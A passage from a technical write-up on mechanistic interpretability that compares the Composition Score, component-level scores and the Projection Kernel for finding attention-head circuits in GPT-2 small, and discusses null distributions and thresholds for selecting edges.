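The value connection gave a similar result with two components instead of one. In the duplicate-token head 3.0, components 3.0.1 and 3.0.2 scored far higher with the S-inhibition heads than the head's other 62 components did. In one comparison, Merullo and colleagues decomposed both sides and scored each component of 3.0 against component 7.9.6. When both sides have rank 1, the strengths cancel and the score is the absolute cosine between the direction written and the direction read. Components 3.0.1 and 3.0.2 were again clear outliers. The researchers then ran the model on long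 sequences of random tokens with some duplicates. The outputs along these two directions separated repeated tokens from new ones quite well, which is the information a duplicate-token head should pass on.

None of the components named so far is the strongest in its head. Going by the last number in each label, which counts from zero, 8.6.2 ranks third, 7.9.6 seventh, and 3.0.1 and 3.0.2 second and third. The whole-head score does badly in this case.

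A component also makes a connection easier to interpret, because everything it writes lies on one line through the origin. Merullo and colleagues replaced the output of head 8.10 with points along the line of component 8.10.1 and measured where head 9.9 attended. They used 200 IOI sentences, half with the indirect object first and half with the subject first. Moving one way along the line shifted 9.9's attention away from the first name, and moving the other way shifted it away from the second, whichever name was correct. The component therefore carries the position of a name rather than the name itself. Its score could not have shown this, since $u$ and $-u$ have the same score.

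But a high component score doesn't show that a component is involved in the IOI task. The researchers ranked the best component of every earlier head by its score with 9.9, and the top one was 8.3.0, which belongs to no class in the IOI circuit. Removing it changed 9.9's preference between the two names by less than 0.01. Head 8.3 may well have a connection to 9.9 that matters on other text, but a search for the highest score alone would have found it before any S-inhibition head.

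Some of this carries over to Pythia-160m, where Merullo and colleagues used path patching to find an S-inhibition head, 6.6, that affects a name-mover head, 9.5. Component 6.6.2 dominates the signal between them, and it has a strong value connection from an induction head, 4.11. Pythia's rotary position embeddings rule out a single QK matrix, so the value connection from 4.11 to 6.6.2 has an ordinary component score, but the link from 6.6 to 9.5 does not.

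### Key connections and signals spread over many directions

The decomposition didn't help with the key connection. When Merullo and colleagues scored the components of previous-token head 4.11 against the keys of induction head 5.5, no component stood out. They don't explain this result, and they concentrate on query and value connections after that. They tested only one pair of heads, so the result doesn't show that key connections in general lack dominant components.

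The number of components a connection uses plausibly depends on how much information it carries. An S-inhibition head has to signal which of two positions to avoid, and one number is enough for that. A previous-token head has to record which token came before, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000. That information is unlikely to fit into one or two directions, so the connection should use many components, each scoring moderately above chance.

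The decomposition could also spread a narrow signal across several singular vectors. Singular vectors are the directions in which a matrix acts most strongly, and there is no obvious reason why training would align a signal with one of them. When several singular values are equal, the choice of their singular vectors is arbitrary, and when the values are nearly equal, small changes to the weights can rotate the vectors by a large angle.

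Rotating a group of writing directions among themselves doesn't change the sum of their squared scores. Suppose the direction that scored 0.30 in the example above lies at equal angles to 16 of the head's components instead of coinciding with one. Each of the 16 then scores about 0.083. If it lies at equal angles to all 64, each scores 0.052, the same as the whole head, and no outlier remains. When there is no outlier, there may therefore be a broad signal, a narrow signal at an angle to the singular vectors, or no connection at all.

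Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, extended the decomposition to MLPs and asked whether one head does several jobs at once. In their view, Merullo and colleagues had studied how heads communicate with each other but not this question. They decomposed the QK and OV matrices of every head and the input and output matrices of every MLP. For each singular direction, they learned a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of it to keep. Training pushed these numbers toward zero while keeping the model's predictions on a task close to the original ones. Where the method suppressed a direction in an OV or MLP matrix, it substituted activations from an altered sentence so that later layers still received familiar inputs.

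On the IOI task, Ahmad and colleagues found that a sparse subset of directions in the name-mover heads was enough to closely reproduce the model's behaviour. Other directions in the same heads appeared to support separate functions. This is consistent with the idea that a whole head is too coarse a unit for scoring, but the learned numbers come from running the model on one task. They measure how much a direction matters on that task, not which later head reads it. The method could choose only among singular directions, so it did not test whether another set of directions would have been sparser. It also adds the bias terms to each matrix before decomposing it, so its component numbers need not match those of Merullo and colleagues.

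### The Projection Kernel

If a signal uses many directions, it makes more sense to compare everything the earlier head can write with everything the later head can read. The columns of the earlier head's $W_O$ span a 64-dimensional subspace of the residual stream, and every vector the head writes (apart from the bias) lies in it. The rows of the later head's $W_Q$, $W_K$ or $W_V$ span another, and that head's queries, keys or values depend only on the part of the stream in that subspace. Yamagiwa and colleagues measure the overlap between the two subspaces with principal angles.

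The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a unit vector in one subspace and a unit vector in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, but using only vectors perpendicular to those already chosen in the same subspace, which gives 64 angles in total. For example, two different planes through the origin in three-dimensional space share a line, so their first principal angle is zero and their second is the angle between the planes.

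In practice no search is necessary. If the columns of $U$ and $U'$ are orthonormal bases of the two subspaces (perpendicular vectors of length 1), the singular values of the 64 × 64 matrix $U^T U'$ are the cosines of the principal angles. The Projection Kernel is the sum of their squares:

$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2\theta_i = \|U^T U'\|_F^2 = \mathrm{tr}(PP')$$

Here $P = UU^T$ and $P' = U'U'^T$ are the matrices that project a vector onto each subspace. The value runs from 0, when the later head reads nothing the earlier head writes, to 64, when the two subspaces coincide. If both subspaces are spanned by vectors from the same set of perpendicular directions, the value is the number of directions they share.

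The kernel is closely related to the score it replaces. A projection matrix is a matrix whose singular values are all 1 or 0, so $\|P\|_F = \sqrt{64} = 8$, and putting $P$ and $P'$ into the Composition Score gives

$$\mathrm{CS}(P', P) = \frac{\|P'P\|_F}{\|P'\|_F \, \|P\|_F} = \frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PK}}}{64} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathrm{PK} = \big(64 \; \mathrm{CS}(P', P)\big)^2$$

Setting every weight to 1 in the previous section's weighted average of squared cosines also gives the Projection Kernel, which is the sum $\sum_{i,j} \cos^2\theta_{ij}$ over all 4,096 pairs of singular directions.

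In the four-dimensional example, the two later heads with Composition Scores of 0.67 and 0.22 both have a Projection Kernel of 1 with the earlier head, because each shares exactly one direction with it.

The first principal angle can locate a single shared direction even if that direction isn't a singular vector, but two subspaces this large nearly always contain some pair of directions that line up fairly well by chance. By a standard result on random projections, the best-aligned pair in two random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional stream has a cosine of about 0.55. Summing over all 64 angles makes the score depend less on one chance alignment. The sum averages $64^2/768 \approx 5.3$ for random subspaces, and Yamagiwa and colleagues also derive an approximate null distribution around that value.

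### What the kernel gains from using subspaces

The Projection Kernel for a key connection uses only $W_O^w$ and $W_K^r$, so unlike the original score, it does not depend on the later head's query weights or the earlier head's value weights. The thin score that Singh and colleagues used also avoids this dependence, but it changes with how one factors the OV matrix. The choice of factors does not affect the kernel, because multiplying $W_O$ on the right by an invertible 64 × 64 matrix does not change its column space.

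For the same reason, rotary position embeddings are no obstacle. They rotate a query or key after $W_Q$ or $W_K$ has produced it, and this invertible step doesn't change which part of the stream the head reads. Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, one of the models to which Yamagiwa and colleagues applied the kernel, uses these embeddings. But as is common in recent models, its heads are also grouped, and each group shares one set of key and value weights. All the heads in a group therefore have the same key and value scores with a given earlier head, so these scores can't distinguish between them.

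Yamagiwa and colleagues tested how far each score depends on preprocessing by folding layer normalisation into the weights of GPT-2 small and centring the output weights. They compared the 20 highest-scoring pairs for each type of connection before and after:

| Connection | Top 20 pairs unchanged, Projection Kernel | Top 20 pairs unchanged, Composition Score |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 19 | 1 |
| Key | 20 | 4 |
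| Value | 18 | 11 |
| Total of 60 | 57 | 16 |

The gains in layer normalisation thus seem to change how strongly heads use their directions far more than they change the subspaces. This is a reason to fold the gains into the weights before computing the Composition Score, but not necessarily to give up the score. Folding is also easier to forget now. As Yamagiwa and colleagues note, TransformerLens used to fold by default when loading a model, but version 3.0.0 of April 2026 introduced a loader that folds only on request. Component numbers such as 8.6.2 also depend on this setting, because folding changes the matrix being decomposed.

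One of their objections to the Composition Score is that inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between the two heads changes it. This objection also applies to the Projection Kernel. They prove that the kernel stays the same if the matrix is a rotation, but a stretch alters the angles. Suppose that in a two-dimensional stream one head writes along (1, 1) and another reads along (1, 0), so the squared cosine is 0.5. If we stretch the first axis by a factor of 3 and shrink the later head's reading weight on it by the same factor, the later head receives the same number as before. But the first head now writes along (3, 1), and the squared cosine is 0.9. In GPT-2 small, layer normalisation limits which matrices can be inserted, as it did for the Composition Score. The near-perfect agreement before and after folding is therefore an empirical result that depends on this model's gains,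 and is not mathematically guaranteed.

### How far the two scores agree

The Projection Kernel and the Composition Score give similar rankings across all 9,504 pairs of heads. Yamagiwa and colleagues measured the agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. They then repeated the calculation using only pairs in the top 3% of at least one score.

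| Connection | All pairs | Top 3% on either score |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 0.885 | −0.251 |
| Key | 0.844 | −0.110 |
| Value | 0.866 | 0.186 |

The second column matters more for finding circuits, because a threshold keeps only pairs near the top, but it exaggerates the disagreement between the scores. It leaves out all the pairs that are low on both scores, which account for much of the overall agreement, and includes every pair that is high on just one. For two normally distributed scores with an overall correlation of 0.87, this selection would reduce the rank correlation to about 0.2. The value connections are close to that figure, so their top pairs may disagree no more than the overall correlation implies. The query and key connections fall well below it, so for them the choice of score does affect which edges the threshold keeps.

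The two scores differ because a small number of directions can dominate the Composition Score. For the five highest-scoring pairs of each type, Yamagiwa and colleagues sorted the 4,096 terms that make up each score. The largest 10 to 100 terms usually accounted for most of the Composition Score, while the terms of the Projection Kernel declined more gradually. High Composition Scores therefore tend to come from pairs in which two strong directions happen to line up. Many of these pairs connect early layers with late ones, and many have a low Projection Kernel.

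Connections from the S-inhibition head 8.10 to the name-mover head 9.6 and the backup name-movers 10.1 and 10.6 are at the top of the kernel's query ranking. These agree with the IOI study, and none of them is among the 20 highest query pairs under the Composition Score. The key ranking includes connections from previous-token heads such as 4.11 to induction heads, whereas the decomposition into components found no outlier for this kind of connection. One would expect this difference if the signal is spread over many directions. However, 4.11 also scores high with many other later heads, so its high scores with induction heads are weaker evidence for those particular connections than they seem.

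The kernel had a clearer advantage in the small two-layer model, where the Composition Score missed one of the two expected key connections. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that the kernel was high for both connections and low for all other pairs.

### Which weights each repair discards

Both repairs remove the strengths that distort the Composition Score, but not in the same places. A component score has no factor for how strongly the earlier head writes a direction, but it keeps the weights of the later head, $p_i$. The Projection Kernel drops the strengths on both sides. The earlier head from the four-dimensional example shows what follows from this, with directions 1 and 2 as its two components:

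| Later head reads | Composition Score | Best component score | Projection Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3, strength 2 each | 0.67 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 2 and 3, strength 2 each | 0.22 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 1 with strength 1, 3 with strength 4 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 1 |
| 1 and 2, strength 2 each | 0.71 | 0.71 | 2 |

Unlike the Composition Score, the component score and the Projection Kernel treat the first two later heads alike. Only the component score drops for the head that mostly reads direction 3 and makes little use of what the earlier head writes. The Projection Kernel is the only score that clearly separates the last head, which reads everything the earlier head writes, from the heads that share one direction with the earlier head.

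Keeping the reading strengths makes sense if the later head's large weights reflect what it responds to. But for query and key connections, these strengths still mix the query and key sides of the QK matrix, as they do in the whole-head score.

Because the Projection Kernel drops all strengths, it can score a negligible connection as highly as a strong one. Suppose the earlier head wrote direction 2 with a strength of 0.001 instead of 1. Its output along that direction would be negligible for inputs of ordinary size, but its Projection Kernel with the head that reads directions 2 and 3 would still be 1. Whether this matters depends on how evenly real heads use their 64 directions. Yamagiwa and colleagues measured this with the effective rank, which is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values after each is divided by their sum. A matrix with 64 equal singular values has an effective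 rank of 64, and one with a single dominant value has an effective rank near 1. The example's original strengths of 3 and 1 give an effective rank of about 1.75 out of a possible 2.

In GPT-2 small, all the query, key, value and output matrices have full rank, and their mean effective rank is fairly close to 64, so treating the directions as equal is a reasonable approximation for most heads. Some heads have an effective rank noticeably below 64, especially in their output weights, and the kernel then counts directions that the head barely writes to.

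The kernel also scores the whole head, so it can dilute a narrow connection just as the Composition Score does. If two heads share one direction exactly and are otherwise unrelated, the Projection Kernel rises from about 5.3 to about 6.2 on a scale that goes up to 64. A threshold can detect this rise only if the kernel varies little among unconnected pairs. A component score could show the shared direction much more clearly if that direction lies close to one of the earlier head's singular vectors and the later head reads it strongly. But scoring the components of every earlier head replaces 28,512 scores with about 1.8 million, some of which will be high by chance.

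## Choosing the threshold from the distribution of scores

Turning a ranked list of edges into a graph requires a rule for which edges to keep. Some rules use only the scores. They keep the edges above a fixed value or percentile, a fixed number of the highest-scoring edges, or the edges whose scores stand out from a head's other scores. A significance test also needs a null distribution, which is the distribution of scores we would expect if two heads' weights had no learned relation to each other.

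### Fixed values, counts and percentiles

A fixed threshold is unreliable across models because the score that unrelated heads get by chance depends on the width of the residual stream. Unrelated heads have a Composition Score of about 0.036 in GPT-2 small, but about 0.125 in a model of width 64, such as the one Singh and colleagues trained. A threshold of 0.1 is therefore nearly three times the chance level in GPT-2 small but below chance in the narrower model. The Projection Kernel has the same problem. A value of 5 is three standard deviations below the chance mean in GPT-2 small but twelve above it in BLOOM-560M, whose heads also use 64 directions but whose residual stream has 1,024 dimensions. Even within one model, folding layer normalisation into the weights changes which edges a fixed Composition Score threshold keeps.

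Keeping the top $k$ edges of each type avoids the problem of scale, because only the order of the scores matters. This rule assumes that one knows roughly how many connections to expect, and that query, key and value connections are equally common. It also never returns an empty graph. If all the heads of GPT-2 small had random subspaces, the diagram would still show the 20 highest Projection Kernels of each type, with values from about 5.64 upwards, and readers could not tell from it that these edges were noise. In models whose heads share key and value weights, ties can also make the choice of the last few edges arbitrary.

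Within a single model, choosing a percentile is equivalent to choosing a count. The top 3%, which Yamagiwa and colleagues used to compare the two scores, is 285 pairs per connection type. The two rules differ across models of different sizes. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, the top 3% is about 15,000 pairs per type. That is reasonable if the share of connected pairs stays constant. But if each head has only a handful of partners regardless of the model's size, the number of real connections grows in proportion to the number of heads, while the number of pairs grows with its square, so a fixed percentile includes more and more noise.

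### Standard deviations above a head's own mean

Merullo and colleagues found that component 8.6.2 scored five standard deviations above the average of the other components in its head. The same method works for whole heads if one compares a head's score for one partner with its scores for all the others.

Comparing each head's scores with that head's own mean corrects for heads that score high with nearly every head they are paired with. In GPT-2 small, Yamagiwa and colleagues found that heads 4.7 and 4.11 have high key scores with many later heads, so both take up many places in an ordinary ranking. The correction would keep only the connections that stand out for each head. Whether that is an improvement depends on the head. Head 4.7 attends mostly to its own position and may relay information to many later heads. If it does, the rule discards real connections because there are so many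 of them.

The rule also assumes that most of a head's scores are noise. Real signals raise the mean and the standard deviation, so they can hide each other. If $k$ out of $n$ scores have the same high value and the rest have the same low value, the high ones lie exactly $\sqrt{(n-k)/k}$ standard deviations above the mean, however large the gap is. For a head with 64 components this gives:

| Components with the high score | Standard deviations above the mean |
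|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9 |
| 2 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 3.9 |
| 8 | 2.6 |
| 16 | 1.7 |

A cut-off at three standard deviations can therefore never find a signal that is spread evenly over eight components. This may partly explain why no component of the previous-token head 4.11 stood out against the keys of induction head 5.5. Setting the cut-off from the median and the median distance from it could help, since a few high scores barely move either. It would not help if the signal raised each component only slightly above the noise.

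The same cut-off is also much harder to pass in early layers, where each head has fewer possible sources. A head in layer 1 can read only from the 12 heads in layer 0, and the highest of 12 scores can be at most about 3.3 standard deviations above their mean. A head in layer 11 has 132 possible sources, which raises the limit to about 11.4.

Merullo and colleagues looked for new connections into name-mover head 9.9 by plotting the highest component score of each earlier head. They picked out heads 6.1, 6.2, 6.7 and 8.3 without stating a cut-off. Such a plot needs its own chance level, because the highest-scoring of 64 unrelated components will usually score above average. If the later head reads its 64 directions with equal strength, the best unrelated component scores about 0.043, compared with 0.036 for a typical one.

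### The chance level of the Composition Score

To find out what unrelated heads would score, suppose we keep both heads' strengths but turn the earlier head's output by a random rotation of the residual stream. The directions it writes could then point anywhere. The squared score is a weighted average of squared cosines with weights $p_i q_j$, where $p_i$ and $q_j$ are the shares of squared strength that the later and earlier heads put into each direction. After the rotation, each written direction is a random unit vector. In a stream of width $d$, its $d$ squared coordinates add up to 1, and none of them is favoured, so each averages $1/d$. The squared cosine with any fixed direction is such a squared coordinate. The weights $p_i q_j$ add up to 1, which gives

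$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CS}^2] = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i,j} p_i \, q_j = \frac{1}{d}$$

At width 768 the square root is about 0.036. The mean score is slightly lower, because the mean of a square root is never above the square root of the mean. The result holds for query, key and value connections, whatever the two heads' strengths are.

The spread does depend on the strengths. If we treat the squared cosines as independent, which is nearly true at this width, the standard deviation of the squared score is about

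$$\frac{1}{d}\sqrt{\frac{2}{n_r \, n_w}}, \qquad n_r = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}, \quad n_w = \frac{1}{\sum_j q_j^2}$$

Here $n_r$ and $n_w$ count how many directions each head effectively uses. They equal 64 if all the strengths are equal and 1 if a single direction dominates. Suppose two pairs of heads both score 0.042, so that their squared scores are 35% above the chance mean. If both heads in the first pair use 64 directions equally, the standard deviation is about 2% of the mean, and the excess is at least 16 standard deviations. If both heads in the second pair effectively use ten directions, the standard deviation is about 14% of the mean, and the excess is an unremarkable 2.5 standard deviations. The same score is therefore far stronger evidence against chance for the first pair, so a significance test for the Composition Score needs a separate spread for each pair.

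Elhage and colleagues subtracted a random baseline that was an empirical average. For random matrices whose entries are independent draws from one normal distribution, this average agrees closely with the derivation above, because such matrices have no preferred direction in the stream. Subtracting the same number from every edge of a given type moves the zero point to the chance level but doesn't change the ranking within that type. They didn't report a spread for the baseline, and they judged from the diagram which connections were substantial.

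If most heads in the two-layer model do score below this baseline, the directions used by unrelated heads tend to overlap less than the baseline implies, and the baseline is too high. A real but modest connection could then score below zero. However, that observation accompanied the diagram with the software error, and the later correction doesn't address it.

### The Projection Kernel between random subspaces

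Since the Projection Kernel ignores strengths, one null distribution serves every pair of heads with the same dimensions. Yamagiwa and colleagues derived its mean and variance. Rotating both subspaces together doesn't change the kernel, so one can rotate the first until it consists of the first $m$ coordinates of the stream. The second is then spanned by the first $m$ columns of a random orthogonal matrix $R$, and the kernel is the sum of the squared entries in the top left $m \times m$ block of $R$:

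$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} R_{ij}^2$$

For GPT-2 small, this is a sum of 4,096 squared entries that average 1/768 each. If the entries were independent, the standard deviation would be $\sqrt{2}\,m/d \approx 0.118$. But each row and each column of $R$ has length 1, so a large entry leaves less room for the others, which reduces the spread. The resulting approximation is a normal distribution with

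$$\text{mean} = \frac{m^2}{d} \approx 5.33, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{2m^2(d-m)^2}{d^2(d-1)(d+2)} \approx 0.0117$$

and hence a standard deviation of about 0.108. The mean and variance are exact, but the normal shape is not. Yamagiwa and colleagues justify it by showing that the entries depend on each other only weakly, and they found a good match with 100,000 simulated pairs of subspaces.

That simulation has too few pairs to check the far tail, where a strict threshold would lie. Of its 100,000 pairs, fewer than one would be expected to score more than 4.6 standard deviations above the mean. A sum of squares is also skewed slightly to the right, so very high values are a little more common than the normal curve predicts. With 4,096 terms the effect is small, and correcting for it would move the strictest cut-off discussed below from 5.83 to about 5.85.

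Two heads that share a single direction have a kernel of about 6.2, nearly eight standard deviations above the chance mean. The kernel could therefore easily detect such a connection, provided that its values for unrelated heads in a trained model vary as little as they do for random subspaces.

### Testing 28,512 edges at once

A random pair scores more than three standard deviations above the mean with a probability of about 0.00135, so a threshold at that level admits about 38 of the 28,512 possible edges by chance. If a graph contained these 38 false edges and the 48 edges of the IOI circuit's main chain, 44% of its edges would be false.

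The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the probability of any false edge in the whole graph below 5%, each edge has to pass a test at a significance level of $0.05/28{,}512$, or about 0.0000018. Its score must therefore be at least 4.64 standard deviations above the mean, which is a Projection Kernel of 5.83. Correcting for each connection type separately, with 9,504 tests each, only lowers the cut-off to 5.81, because the tail of a normal distribution falls off steeply.

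Avoiding every false edge is a demanding standard if ablations will later test the edges anyway. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false edges among those kept, and the usual way to control it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. One converts each score into a p-value, the probability that chance would produce a score at least as high, and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. One then finds the largest $k$ for which

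$$p_{(k)} \le 0.05 \times \frac{k}{28{,}512}$$

and keeps the first $k$ edges. The cut-off adapts to the data, because a model with many strong connections gets a more lenient one:

| Rule | Standard deviations above the mean | Projection Kernel | False edges to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three standard deviations | 3.00 | 5.66 | 38 |
| False discovery rate of 5%, 1,000 edges kept | 2.92 | 5.65 | At most 50 |
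| False discovery rate of 5%, 50 edges kept | 3.75 | 5.74 | At most 2.5 |
| Bonferroni at 5% | 4.64 | 5.83 | 0.05 |

If 1,000 edges pass, the procedure's threshold is lower than three standard deviations, and the 50 false edges among them would be a small part of the graph. If only 50 pass, the threshold is closer to Bonferroni's.

Edges that share a head may not be independent. This doesn't change the expected number of false edges, but they may cluster, for example around one head that overlaps with everything. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. A stricter version, which divides each limit by about 11, holds under any dependence.

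The number of tests one corrects for should depend on how one found the edge. Merullo and colleagues scored 8.6.2 against a name-mover head that the IOI study had already connected to head 8.6. The four S-inhibition heads have 256 components between them, and if their scores were normally distributed, a score of five standard deviations would be extremely unlikely by chance. Searching the components of every earlier head, for all three connection types, involves about 1.8 million scores, so one would expect about 0.5 false positives at that level. A Bonferroni cut-off for this search would be about 5.4 standard deviations, so a score that confirms a known connection may not be enough to identify a new one.

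### Trained weights do not follow the random null

All these calculations assume that unrelated heads in a trained model resemble random subspaces. Yamagiwa and colleagues tested this by comparing the distribution of Projection Kernels in GPT-2 small with the distribution for random subspaces. They used all 16 pairings of query, key, value and output weights between an earlier and a later head, including pairings that the model's computation doesn't use. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ more.

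The divergence was large for the three real connection types, in which the earlier head's output feeds into the later head's queries, keys or values, as we would expect if trained heads communicate. But it was also large for pairings of the same kind of weight, such as the query weights of two heads. Two heads can't communicate through their queries. Their query weights overlap because both heads read similar information from the residual stream.

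This background overlap is large enough to be a serious problem for the test. The average Projection Kernel over all pairings of the same kind was 7.65, more than 21 standard deviations above the random mean, so the average pair would easily pass even the Bonferroni cut-off. The paper doesn't give the corresponding average for the real connection types, but their large divergence suggests that far too many of them would pass to include in a circuit.

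One likely reason is that a trained model doesn't use all 768 dimensions of its stream evenly. Elhage and colleagues found that token embeddings in wide models were concentrated in a relatively small fraction of the dimensions. Heads that read token identity would all have to read from those dimensions, even if the heads were otherwise unrelated. Random 64-dimensional subspaces would have an average kernel of 7.65 if the stream had only about 535 dimensions. Moderate crowding is enough to make a mean of 5.33 with a standard deviation of 0.108 the wrong baseline, even if the model doesn't strictly confine itself to 535 dimensions.

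The pairing of the earlier head's value weights with the later head's output weights came closest to the random distribution, but even its spread was noticeably different. Yamagiwa and colleagues therefore advise caution with significance tests against this null distribution. They call for a baseline built from the observed weights but don't build one.

A low p-value rejects the hypothesis that two heads have random subspaces. That hypothesis was already implausible for a trained model, and rejecting it doesn't establish that one head uses what the other writes. The null is still useful as a lower limit, because a kernel near 5.33 gives no evidence of a special relation between two heads. They could still have a narrow connection if the rest of their overlap is low.

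### Nulls built from real weights

A better null would keep the overlap that all heads have in common and remove only the relation between the two heads being scored. Randomly rotating one of the two heads doesn't achieve this. For the Projection Kernel, it gives the same null as before, because a random rotation turns any subspace into a uniformly random one. For the Composition Score, it improves on random matrices of the same shape, because it keeps the heads' strengths and gives each pair the right spread around $1/d$. But the rotated head no longer tends to use the crowded part of the stream, so common overlap still counts as evidence of a connection.

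Shuffling the weights also removes the background that the null should preserve. Permuting the 768 coordinates of one head's output weights keeps the head's strengths and the sizes of its individual weights, but any coordinates that many heads use heavily no longer line up across heads. Shuffling all entries of a matrix independently destroys the strengths as well and leaves something close to a random matrix.

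Pairs in the impossible order keep much more of it. Here one scores the output of a later head against the queries, keys or values of an earlier one. Both heads are real and come from the same trained stream, but the later head's output can't reach the earlier head at the same token position, and the earlier layers have already finished by the time it is written. Any overlap must have another cause. There are 9,504 such pairs for each connection type, exactly as many as in the possible order, which allows a simple estimate of the false discovery rate:

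$$\text{estimated rate} = \frac{\text{impossible edges above the cut-off}}{\text{possible edges above the cut-off}}$$

If 300 possible edges and 15 impossible ones exceed a cut-off, about 5% of the 300 are probably background. This estimate needs no formula for the null distribution. The impossible edges are less suited to a Bonferroni test, because their 9,504 scores are too few to establish a p-value much below 0.0001.

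Yamagiwa and colleagues measured this null, though they don't describe it that way. They paired an earlier head's query, key or value weights with a later head's output weights, which is the impossible order. Unlike the real connection types, these pairings had small divergences from the random distribution. This suggests that the large divergence of the real connections doesn't come only from crowding in the stream, and that a threshold based on the impossible order would not be extremely high. But the paper doesn't use these scores to set a threshold, and it reports no test with rotated or shuffled weights. Elhage and colleagues and Merullo and colleagues don't report such tests either.

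The impossible order is an imperfect control because reversing a pair also changes which parts of the stream the scores compare. Early heads read a stream that consists mostly of embeddings, while late heads write into one that already contains the output of many layers. In GPT-2 small, the same matrix embeds the input tokens and converts the final vector into predictions, so late heads that promote particular tokens may write in directions that early heads read. This would raise the null scores and make the test too strict. The problem should be smaller for pairs in neighbouring layers, where both heads read a similar stream.

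### Separate cut-offs for connection types and layers

In a trained model, a common cut-off for query, key and value connections could favour one type over another. Value scores have a different denominator from query and key scores, and the norms in these denominators vary with depth. In GPT-2 small, Yamagiwa and colleagues found that the QK norm is large in layer 0 and falls with depth, while the OV norm gradually rises. The rank correlation between value scores and their denominators was −0.386. A purely random null gives no reason to treat the connection types differently, because random rotations give all three the same chance level.

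The shape of the signal may also differ between query, key and value connections. A rule that selects outlying components would keep the query and value connections that Merullo and colleagues examined but miss the key connection. A separate cut-off for keys wouldn't solve this if no component stands out.

The distance between layers also affects the scores. Yamagiwa and colleagues note, for example, that the Composition Score is high for value connections from layer 1 to layer 11. Such connections are possible, but one would not expect them to dominate the model. If they score high mainly because of how the weights change with depth, a separate threshold for each distance would remove many of them. However, the number of head pairs at each distance would then vary widely, from 1,584 in adjacent layers to only 144 between layers 0 and 11, the greatest distance.

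One could also rank the edges separately for every pair of layers, but each group would then have only 144 scores per connection type, too few to estimate a strict percentile reliably. Keeping the same share of each group would also assume that connections are spread evenly through the model. In the IOI circuit, previous-token head 4.11 feeds induction heads in layer 5, which has three (5.5, 5.8 and 5.9). If it feeds all three, taking the top 1% of key edges from layer 4 to layer 5 would keep only one of those connections, while a pair of layers with no real connections would still contribute an edge.

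A less drastic option is to subtract each group's median from its scores, divide by the group's typical spread, and apply one cut-off to the whole model. This removes drift in scores between layers without fixing the number of edges in each group, but it also removes any real difference in how strongly layers communicate on average.

Yamagiwa and colleagues made a related choice in measuring how much each head acts as a hub. Heads in early layers have fewer possible sources, which can lower their scores as receivers. They did not correct for this by dividing by the number of possible sources, because doing so inflated the scores of early heads. Their diagrams likewise use one ranking for each connection type across all layers.

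### The top 10, 20 and 30 edges in GPT-2 small

Yamagiwa and colleagues drew diagrams with the 10, 20 and 30 highest-scoring edges of each type, which show how much the cut-off matters. To see whether the edges fell on heads with a known role, they labelled 36 of the 144 heads. The labels mostly follow the classes of the IOI study, but they replaced one duplicate-token head and added more previous-token and induction heads based on their own measurements.

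| Edges per type | Score | Heads in the diagram | Edges in total | Edges joining two labelled heads | Edges with at least one labelled head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Projection Kernel | 30 | 30 | 10 (33%) | 22 (73%) |
| 20 | Projection Kernel | 52 | 60 | 18 (30%) | 42 (70%) |
| 30 | Projection Kernel | 58 | 90 | 22 (24%) | 61 (68%) |
| 10 | Composition Score | 30 | 30 | 3 (10%) | 9 (30%) |
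| 20 | Composition Score | 46 | 60 | 3 (5%) | 20 (33%) |
| 30 | Composition Score | 61 | 90 | 10 (11%) | 37 (41%) |

Among pairs of heads chosen at random, regardless of layer, about 6% would join two labelled heads and 44% would include at least one. The Projection Kernel's percentages are well above both of these baselines at every cut-off. The Composition Score's are close to the 6% baseline and below the 44% one.

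The percentages in the table are cumulative, so they don't show directly how quickly the additional edges get worse. For the Projection Kernel, 10 of the first 30 edges join two labelled heads, then 8 of the next 30, and 4 of the last 30. A useful ranking should decline gradually like this, but the decline has no obvious break at which to set the threshold. For the Composition Score, the counts are 3, 0 and 7. The last batch is the best, so a stricter cut-off would not have given a cleaner graph.

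The three connection types also contribute very unequally, so an equal quota for each can fill a third of the diagram with value edges that add almost nothing to the known circuit. In the Projection Kernel diagram with 20 edges per type, 18 edges join two labelled heads, and only one of these, from 10.0 to 11.3, is a value edge. The diagram includes none of the value connections from duplicate-token or induction heads to S-inhibition heads, although they are an essential part of the IOI circuit.

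These counts are a generous test because they include any edge between two labelled heads, even if the IOI study did not find that connection. Several of the highest-scoring query edges, such as 10.0 to 11.2, connect name-mover heads of different kinds, though the main role of these heads in the circuit is to write directly to the output. The test can also miss edges that serve other behaviours, because many unlabelled heads probably have functions that nobody has identified yet.

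Yamagiwa and colleagues chose 20 edges per type mainly because the diagram was readable. They found the version with 10 sparse, though it still showed key connections from previous-token to induction heads. The version with 30 was dense and included more unlabelled heads from the middle layers. Even that version left out the connections from duplicate-token and induction heads to the keys of the S-inhibition heads, because those connections have small Projection Kernels. Lowering the cut-off enough to include them would also admit every unrelated edge with a higher score.

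## Choosing the threshold from the model's behaviour

The scores in GPT-2 small have no obvious break between real connections and noise, so another option is to choose a task, such as completing the IOI sentences, and keep the smallest graph that still performs it. This method doesn't need a null distribution, but it does need prompts, a measure of performance, and a way to switch off everything outside the graph.

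### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that survives when only the circuit works normally. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines it as

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

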